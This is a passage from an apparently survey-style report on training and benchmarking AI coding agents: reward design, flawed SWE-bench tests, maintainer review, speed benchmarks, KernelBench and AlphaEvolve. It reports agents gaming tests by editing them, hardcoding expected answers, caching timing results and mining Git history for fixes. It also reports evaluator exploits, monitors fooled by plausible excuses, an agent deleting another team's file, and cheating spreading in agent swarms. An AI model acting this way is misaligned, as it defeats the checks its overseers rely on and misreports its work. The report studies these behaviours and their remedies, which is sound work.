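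Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B without running tests. They gave the model a bug report and the relevant files, then scored its patch from 0 to 1 by how closely the text matched the developer's patch, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted. This method can use millions of old pull requests without setting up any of the projects. Given the right files and one attempt, the trained model solved 34.8% of Verified. The original model solved 5.4%, but that is a poor baseline because it had trouble with formatting. A version trained to copy worked solutions solved 29.6%, so reinforcement learning added about five points.

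The drawback is that a correct patch can differ from the developer's. SWE-agent's four-line fix for the `requests` library passed the hidden tests, but it would have lost reward for not calling `to_native_string`.

A trained verifier can also supply the reward, as in *SWE-RM* (2025). When a verifier is used to choose among patches, it only has to rank the best one first. In training, its score is the reward, so it also has to separate correct patches from incorrect ones accurately, and about 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 should be correct.

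### Assigning credit in long runs

In the example with four runs, every action in the successful run gets an advantage of 1.73, including any pointless searches. Every action in a failed run gets −0.58, even if the agent found the right file and nearly fixed the bug. When a run has a hundred steps or more, a single reward at the end gives very little information about which steps mattered.

SWE-MILE, the training method of Cui and colleagues, adds small rewards for measurable progress. One part depends on how many of the relevant files the agent has seen. The other depends on the hidden tests, which a second container runs after every change to the code:

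Φ = p − 0.1 · [any test broken] − 0.5 · b

Here p is the share of target tests now passing, b is the share of previously passing tests now broken, and the bracket equals 1 if any are broken and 0 otherwise. The reward for each step is 0.2 times the change in Φ.

For the `median` bug, suppose there is one target test and ten older ones. The first fix passes the target test but breaks the test for `[1, 2, 3]`, so Φ rises from 0 to 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85 and the edit earns 0.17. The corrected version raises Φ to 1 and earns another 0.03. Breaking a test and then repairing it earns nothing overall. Earlier steps receive a small share of later gains because a good edit often depends on a good search.

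These rewards are added to a simpler advantage, which is a run's reward minus the average reward of the other runs. If one of 16 runs succeeds, each failed run gets −1/15, or about −0.07. A failed run that stopped after the first `median` fix would still get −0.07 + 0.17 = 0.10 for that edit, so the edit would become more likely.

Qwen3.5-9B solved 53.6% of Verified. Cui and colleagues raised this to 58.2% with ordinary group-relative training and to 63.8% with SWE-MILE. On SWE-Bench Pro, the corresponding scores were 30.8%, 33.9% and 39.3%. Ordinary training also lengthened the average run on Verified from 80 turns to 114, whereas SWE-MILE lengthened it only to 82. Leaving out the test rewards lowered the Verified score by 3.1 points, and leaving out the file rewards lowered it by 1.8. Each score is the best of several taken during training, so all of them are probably a little high.

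SWE-TRACE, another 2026 method, has a language model grade each run against criteria written for the task. In the same comparison it reached 60.5%, but its runs averaged 117 turns.

### Better first attempts or better use of feedback

A trained model could score higher because it writes better code from the start or because it learns more from errors. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, separated the two on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The model wrote up to three programs per problem and saw the results of a few public tests after each one. The reward was 1 if the final program passed the private tests and −1 if it failed. They trained the model with PPO, which trains a second model to predict the expected reward instead of comparing runs in a group.

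They tested the models both with feedback and with three programs written independently:

| Model | Independent programs, before → after training | With feedback, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% → 9.7% | 10.5% → 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% → 30.3% | 27.4% → 40.1% |

Most of the improvement appeared only with feedback, and the smaller model got worse without it. Before training, both models often repeated the same program after seeing an error, which helps explain why repair had little advantage over fresh attempts in earlier studies.

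Gehring and colleagues tested whether the models used the error messages by substituting messages from unrelated problems. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly, so some of the gain came from trying more varied programs.

Practicing with feedback during training also mattered. The 70B model scored only 32.9% with feedback when it had trained on single programs, and training it to copy successful multi-step runs left it at 27.2%, about where it started.

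The evidence is less direct for agents in large repositories. Mehta and colleagues found that the median run on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98 after training. In the runs they read, the original model tended to test only cases that its code already handled, while the trained model based its tests on the requirements. Tests based on the requirements would give the model more useful feedback, but the runs they read all came from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they show the change at its best. Better first edits could also have shortened the runs.

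### Training and the scaffold

Training can make a model less dependent on a particular scaffold. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three unmodified scaffolds. Its score on Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. Mehta and colleagues trained their model with only a shell, but its gains on SWE-Marathon came when it ran in Claude Code.

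Skills learned on one task don't always carry over so well to others. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, fine-tuned a 92-billion-parameter company model on 4,572 successful runs in OpenCode, most of which renamed functions or classes throughout a project. The model also improved at fixing bugs, by 5.0 points on Verified in OpenCode, and its average scores rose in all four scaffolds they tested. But it got better at writing new repositories in two scaffolds and worse in the other two.

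## When the tests pass and the code is still wrong

Repair loops, patch selection and reinforcement learning rely on tests to tell good code from bad. Tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code, and an agent can pass them by cheating.

All three can happen with the `median` function. If the only test checks that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2.5, the agent's first fix passes, though it is wrong for lists of odd length. If the tests import a helper function that isn't in the bug report, a correct fix without that function fails. And if the agent keeps its first fix but adds a line that returns 2 for exactly `[1, 2, 3]`, both the old and new tests pass, but `[1, 2, 6]` still gives the wrong answer.

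### What a pass is worth

Suppose a share c of an agent's candidate patches is correct, and the tests accept a wrong patch with probability f. If correct patches always pass, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

c / (c + (1 − c)f)

Passing the tests is weaker evidence that code is correct on tasks the agent rarely solves. Suppose the tests accept every correct candidate and 10% of the wrong ones. If half of the candidates are correct, 91% of those that pass are correct. If only 5% are correct, that share falls to 34%, because out of 1,000 candidates, all 50 correct ones pass, but so do 95 of the 950 wrong ones.

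Making more attempts doesn't make an accepted patch more likely to be correct. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct (c = 0.05), and the tests accept every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones. An agent that keeps trying until a patch passes has a 96% chance of getting one accepted within 20 tries, but that patch has a 34% chance of being correct. Raising that to 90% would require tests that accept no more than about 0.6% of wrong patches.

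The formula also gives too high a figure if the tests reject some correct code. If they reject half of the correct patches, the 34% falls to 21%. And f probably rises when the agent can see the tests, because the agent then revises its code to fit them.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that the share is higher. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). That is already 16% of the benchmark, without counting any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit.

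In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required solutions to match details of the human fix. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human fix introduced and the description never mentions, so most other solutions fail before any test runs. SWE-bench's filters were supposed to remove such tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description left out. A task from the math library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

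This audit provides little evidence about tests that are too weak. Models pass weak tests easily, so few tasks with such tests would have been among the 138.

### Answers the models had seen

OpenAI's other reason for dropping Verified was that models had trained on the answers, since the bugs and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

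OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task, given only the task's ID.

This affects how to read current scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on Verified, which leaves 15 failed tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed ones, the model passed 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. We can't tell from the score whether the model remembered the fixes, whether it used the project's conventions to guess what the tests required, or whether the reviewers were too strict.

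An agent can also find the answer while it works. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS caught agents searching a project's Git history for the later fix or getting the repaired version from GitHub. The original setup restored the old files but left the later commits in the repository. In its own copy of the benchmark, CAIS gave agents a new repository with a single commit and blocked GitHub's addresses. The single commit also removes the older history, which a human programmer might use to find out why a line is there. CAIS warns that other copies may still leak the fix, and that stronger models may find other ways around its restrictions.

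### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and more realistic than Verified. Its public set has 731 longer tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Within eight months, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Codex agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

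In this audit, the agents found that 4.1% of all tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Most of the other faults, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements, make scores too low.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. The top model scored 80.3%, so it would have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The repaired version by Dan and colleagues removes many of these doubts but leaves little room to compare strong models.

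### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by five models. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that these projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

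After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the hidden tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is uncertain because, with 47 patches, the true human rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

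Some patches were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's style. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug, even though they passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without properly fixing the bug. Later Claude models mainly improved in code quality.

The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to review comments, which human programmers normally get. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

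### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition benchmark that scores code by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria, including "blockers" that a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that misses a blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

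Ordinary tests check the behavior, and three other checks deal with faults that SWE-bench misses or causes:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code. A test that passes there hasn't captured the bug.
- A scope check limits which files the patch may touch and how much it may change.
- If a solution uses different function names or error messages from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.

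Each author also had to test the task's grading by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution and by writing a valid solution unlike the reference.

One task requires a helper function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so no ordinary test would catch this. But if somebody later changes the helper to write to a file, only the first line of that warning would go there. The task's author considered this a blocker, though another maintainer might have let it through.

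Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in grading errors over SWE-Bench Pro. They apply the figure in one place to wrong solutions that pass, and in another to both those and correct solutions that fail. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because the tasks are private.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines. The new criteria emphasize thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and a similar function nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the human-written code the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding mistakes in that code.

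On version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3, which nearly solved the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, scored 17.7%. So two models with almost equal scores on bug-repair tests can score far apart when the request is vague and the grader also checks design.

### After the merge

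Another way to judge agents' code is to track it in real projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not clearly differ from the human rate.

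*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracked individual lines of code and found that agents' lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human lines. But when Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis on other data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the result changed with the method used to classify changes as corrective. Simple keyword rules, a common method, agreed poorly with human labels.

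Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code and analyzed their survival in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in almost all of the analyses. Devin works with less supervision, and when every line was treated as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed its code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines at once. After accounting for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

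These studies cover only merged code, so they provide little evidence about patches that maintainers would reject. Code can also survive because nobody uses it.

### Agents that game the tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by giving agents tasks they couldn't solve honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and had a model change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so a test might require the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` to be 3 instead of 2.5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The researchers instructed agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

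GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which are much shorter. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognized the tested input and returned the expected answer, changed how the program compares values, or made a function give different answers to the same call. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

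These rates don't show how often agents cheat in normal work, because an honest agent always fails these tasks. But many real benchmark tasks also have tests that contradict the task description or require more than it states. Zhong and colleagues also found some cheating on the original tasks, where an honest solution was possible.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for newer models on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

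| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the seven models with the lowest rates were all from those two companies. Gray Swan's definition of cheating goes beyond gaming tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The drop from GPT-5's 76% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests differ in almost every way. But the spread among current models shows that the choice of model matters a great deal.

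### Remedies and their costs

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Remedy | Effect on cheating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5: 92% → 1% on short problems, 66% → 54% on repositories | No significant loss on normal short problems |
| Hidden tests | Almost none left | Fewer normal tasks solved |
| Read-only tests | Prevents edits to tests, but not other cheats | Little or none |
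| Option to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5: 54% → 9%; o3: 49% → 12% | Small loss on normal tasks |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models: 38% → 33% | Normal tasks solved: 83% → 80% |

Giving the agent the option to stop seems to be the best trade-off for OpenAI's models, but it reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Making tests read-only suits Claude better, because editing them was its main way of cheating. Hiding the tests works for all models but removes the feedback that a repair loop needs. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and keep others for the final check.

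A second model can also read the record of a run and look for cheating. In ImpossibleBench, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on repositories. In one case, the task was to stop using outdated names for two database settings. The agent kept giving priority to an old name, as the faulty test required, and called this backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a similar monitor in its cybersecurity tests and treats the results as lower bounds because monitors miss some cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) needs no monitor because its tasks include built-in ways to cheat that a program can detect.

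When agents work in teams, rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop its teammates from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

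The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Deleting a cheat from the shared repository would therefore not be enough for agents that have already read it. They would probably also need to restart with an empty history, which would erase whatever else they had learned about the task.

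## Making programs faster and finding new algorithms

When the goal is a faster program or a better algorithm, the evaluator returns a score instead of a pass or fail. The program still has to pass its tests, but passing them doesn't mean the agent has finished. If an agent makes the `median` function 10% faster, the output doesn't show whether a version ten times faster exists. Benchmarks for this kind of work therefore often use a human expert's result as the target.

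Scores are also noisy, since the same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. Suppose an agent tries 20 edits that have no effect on speed, and timing errors have a standard deviation of 3%. The fastest of the 20 will look about 5.6% faster on average, because picking the best result selects for lucky timing errors. The agent has to time that edit again before it can trust the gain.

A small improvement can also get in the way of a larger one. `median` sorts the whole list to find the middle item. Skipping the sort for lists already in order would save a little time. A selection algorithm, which finds the middle item without fully sorting the list, could save more on long lists. But a first version in plain Python might well be slower than the built-in sort, which runs as compiled C, and an agent that keeps only edits that raise the score would then discard that version.

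### Measuring speed in whole repositories

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks built from the histories of 10 projects, each based on a change in which an expert made some operation faster. The agent gets the old code and a script that times one workload. It succeeds if its patched code passes the correctness checks and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's version. Opt@1 is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds.

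When a task has several speed tests, GSO combines the speedups s₁ to s_n with a harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/s_n)

Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, which is a speedup of 0.1. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2. With the harmonic mean, a huge gain on one test can't mask a slowdown on another.

SWE-fficiency (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498 tasks from nine Python projects. Its speedup ratio is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert makes a workload 5 times faster and the agent makes it 1.2 times faster, the ratio is 0.24. A third benchmark, SWE-Perf, has 140 tasks and uses the projects' own unit tests to measure speed.

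Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine to check whether each patch still met the benchmark's own rule for including the task. Patches met the rule in every run for 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, 39 of the 102 GSO tasks and 11 of the 140 SWE-Perf tasks. GSO's rule is strict, and 91 of its expert patches were faster than the original code in every run. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, because its median expert patch changed the running time by 0.03%, which is far too little to measure reliably.

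### From under 5% to 44%

In May 2025, every agent Shetty and colleagues tested scored below 5% on GSO. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* now lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, though it doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Some successes may not be real optimizations. Shetty and Jain (2025) found agents tampering with the evaluation, tailoring code to the test inputs and removing features to look faster. The GSO leaderboard therefore also reports a score that excludes detected cheating.

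On SWE-fficiency, the best model in Ma and colleagues' paper, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, which they describe as less than 0.23 times the expert speedup. That makes agents sound much worse than they usually were. The official score is a harmonic mean over all tasks, and a single disastrous task can count up to 1,000 times as much as one where the agent equals the expert. Chen, Sun and colleagues recalculated the scores with that limit lowered to two:

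| Model | Official score | Score with the lower limit | Median speedup ratio | Tasks where it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 8% |

On a typical task, the stronger models' code ran about as fast as the expert's. One task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's official score. Such a heavy penalty makes sense for someone who can't tolerate a severe slowdown, but it makes the score a poor measure of the agent's usual work.

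### Where agents fall short

Agents often work on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues found that over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents also stopped early. When they fell short of the expert, their median run ended after 30 to 50 actions, although they could take 100.

One task involved comparing columns in the pandas library. The expert made the workload 20.5 times faster by avoiding a slow data conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it 2.3 times faster by adding a shortcut for data without missing values. The tests passed and the program was clearly faster, so the agent had little reason to continue.

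Agents also struggle with low-level languages. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini reached the target on 21.4% of the GSO tasks that experts had solved in Python alone, but on only 4.0% of those that also involved languages such as C.

A longer run didn't solve these problems. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini either one run of 400 steps or eight runs of 50 steps, counting the best of the eight. The long run succeeded on 2.0% of tasks and the short ones on 8.8%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 5.0% and 11.8%. They used the benchmark's own tests to choose the best short run, which gave the short runs an advantage.

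### A loop that continues after the first gain

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the feedback the agent receives. Before the agent starts, the scaffold runs a profiler and gives the agent a summary of where the program spends its time, including inside compiled code. When the agent submits a patch, the scaffold rebuilds the project, runs the tests that the patch could affect, and profiles the program again. It makes the agent continue for up to five submissions and keeps the fastest correct patch.

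In one run, GPT-5.1 had to speed up text replacement in the NumPy library. Its first two submissions added shortcuts and reached speedups of 1.40 and 2.36. The profiler showed that creating a separate object for every item still took a lot of time, so the agent wrote a new routine in C and reached 5.56. Removing a repeated length check brought the speedup to 5.87. The fifth submission was slightly slower, and the scaffold returned the fourth.

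Deng and colleagues tested the kinds of feedback separately. These are the shares of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert, after excluding detected cheats:

| Feedback between submissions | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loop (OpenHands) | 19.6% | 26% |
| Timing | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timing and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
| All three | 39.2% | 74% |

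For this kind of work, the profiler was the most useful addition to timing. When the agent got test results but no profiler, its patches were correct more often but no more likely to match the expert, and on GSO fewer of them gave any substantial speedup. Putting profiling instructions in the prompt wasn't enough either, as an agent that had to decide when to profile scored 16.7% on GSO.

PerfAgent's full loop also beat five separate OpenHands runs per task, even though the hidden tests chose the best of the five. On GSO, PerfAgent solved 39.2% of tasks at $2.88 per task, while the five runs solved 26.5% at $11.01. The two systems use different scaffolds, so not all of the difference comes from feedback. Still, revising one solution worked better here than making extra attempts, whereas Shetty and colleagues found the opposite when they only allowed more steps.

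Feedback on speed also encourages cheating. SWE-fficiency's script times the same workload repeatedly, so an agent can save the first answer and return it on every later run. When Deng and colleagues gave agents only this timing, 18 of the patches that matched the expert on the 100 tasks were cheats, and 14 of those kept results or other data between runs. Timing only the first run reduced the number of cheats to three. *PERFOPT-Bench*, a smaller benchmark from 2026, likewise found that large speedups could come from faulty measurement or shortcuts, so it calls raw speedup unreliable.

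### KernelBench and fast_p

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, in parallel on a graphics processor. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 computations written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and models are asked to write faster versions. The computations are divided into three levels, in order: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 whole neural networks.

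The main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch:

fast_p = (1/N) Σ_i [kernel i is correct and speedup_i > p]

The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes five kernels with speedups of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 2.5 and 8, but the last one gives wrong answers, so its bracket is 0 despite its speed. The other four are correct, so fast₀ is 80%. Two of those four beat PyTorch, so fast₁ is 40%, and one is more than twice as fast as PyTorch, so fast₂ is 20%.

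The table compares the first fast₁ results with a test from 2026:

| Level | Best single attempt, 2025 | With repeated feedback, 2025 | GPT-5.5, best of five, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 12% | 43% | 52.0% |
| Sequences | 36% | 72% | 64.9% |
| Whole networks | 12% | 18% | 32.0% |

The last column understates the progress because the 2026 test was stricter and GPT-5.5 got no feedback. That test comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which found two faults in the usual evaluation.

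One fault in KernelBench was a slow baseline. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and a PyTorch user can switch this on with one line of code. KernelBench had left it off, so a kernel that merely used the faster mode looked like an improvement. The other fault was that the test inputs were never negative. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves such inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned it as it was, which passed the correctness check with a 374-fold speedup.

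Zhang and colleagues turned on PyTorch's faster mode and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models averaged above 1 at any level. But a user could keep PyTorch's version wherever it was faster, so the share of tasks where the model's kernel is faster matters more in practice than the average speedup.

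Agents that revise their kernels can do better than a model that answers once, but their results are even harder to compare. Timings in long agent runs vary so much that *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the median time instead of the average. A few extreme results can also dominate an average. For example, *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the system KernelBlaster with an arithmetic mean speedup of 10.2 on the second level, but a geometric mean of 2.6.

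### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2025, soon after KernelBench appeared, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated PyTorch operations into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs, and improved the resulting kernels by repeated selection. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon tried the kernels and found that one with a listed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch.

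Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This can happen if the evaluator runs the original operation first and leaves its answer in memory. A kernel that requests an uninitialized block of the same size may receive the one holding that answer and return it without computing anything.

Sakana apologized, made its evaluation stricter and revised its results. Its researchers later published a more robust benchmark with more varied inputs and settings. *LLM4LLM* lists the AI CUDA Engineer with mean speedups of 1.36 (arithmetic) and 1.21 (geometric) on KernelBench's second level. These gains are useful but far smaller than those Sakana first announced.

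### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The AI CUDA Engineer used a form of evolutionary search, in which a system keeps many programs and builds new ones from the more promising. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, had earlier produced new mathematics this way, evolving one short Python function at a time. One of its functions built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, while the largest previously known set had 496.

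AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole programs in several languages, and it needs thousands of model calls where FunSearch could need millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. A **store** holds earlier programs and their scores. It keeps them in partly separate groups, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.
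2. The system chooses a **parent** to change and a few other programs as inspiration. It favors high scores but also variety.
3. It writes a **prompt** with these programs, their scores and any advice from the user.
4. A Gemini model proposes an **edit**. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the new program in **stages**, starting with quick tests, so that bad programs don't use up expensive ones.
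6. The program **returns to the store** with its score and may become a parent.

SWE-agent follows a single line of revisions, whereas AlphaEvolve can return to a program from hundreds of edits ago. AlphaEvolve might keep a slow first version of the selection algorithm for `median` because it differs from the other stored programs, and a later edit could make it fast. But the method needs an evaluator that can score thousands of programs with little computation. Most bug reports don't come with one, and a pass-or-fail test can't show which of two failed patches is closer to working.

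AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best existing result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and a faster kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

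Its developers tested the parts by removing them one at a time, on matrix multiplication and on another geometry problem. Results got worse without the evolution, the extra context in the prompt, the evolution of the prompts themselves, the ability to change the whole program, or the stronger model. The version without evolution kept giving the model the same starting program, so the comparison shows that building on earlier results helps, but doesn't show that doing so requires such an elaborate system.

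### How much the search adds

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Because AlphaEvolve isn't public, the paper uses ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. The first simple method asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, randomly picks some of the programs that ran, regardless of score, includes them in the next prompt, and repeats. Each method had $20 per problem, the same prompts and models from the same family.

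| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

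Across all nine problems, successive batches beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent programs beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. These results support building on earlier programs, but not ShinkaEvolve's more complicated way of choosing them. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have greatly affected its results. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its lead on the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch one in the middle, shows that the $20 results don't establish what a long search can do.

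How the problem was set up often mattered more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve with packing circles. It reached its best published result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one with a minimal prompt.

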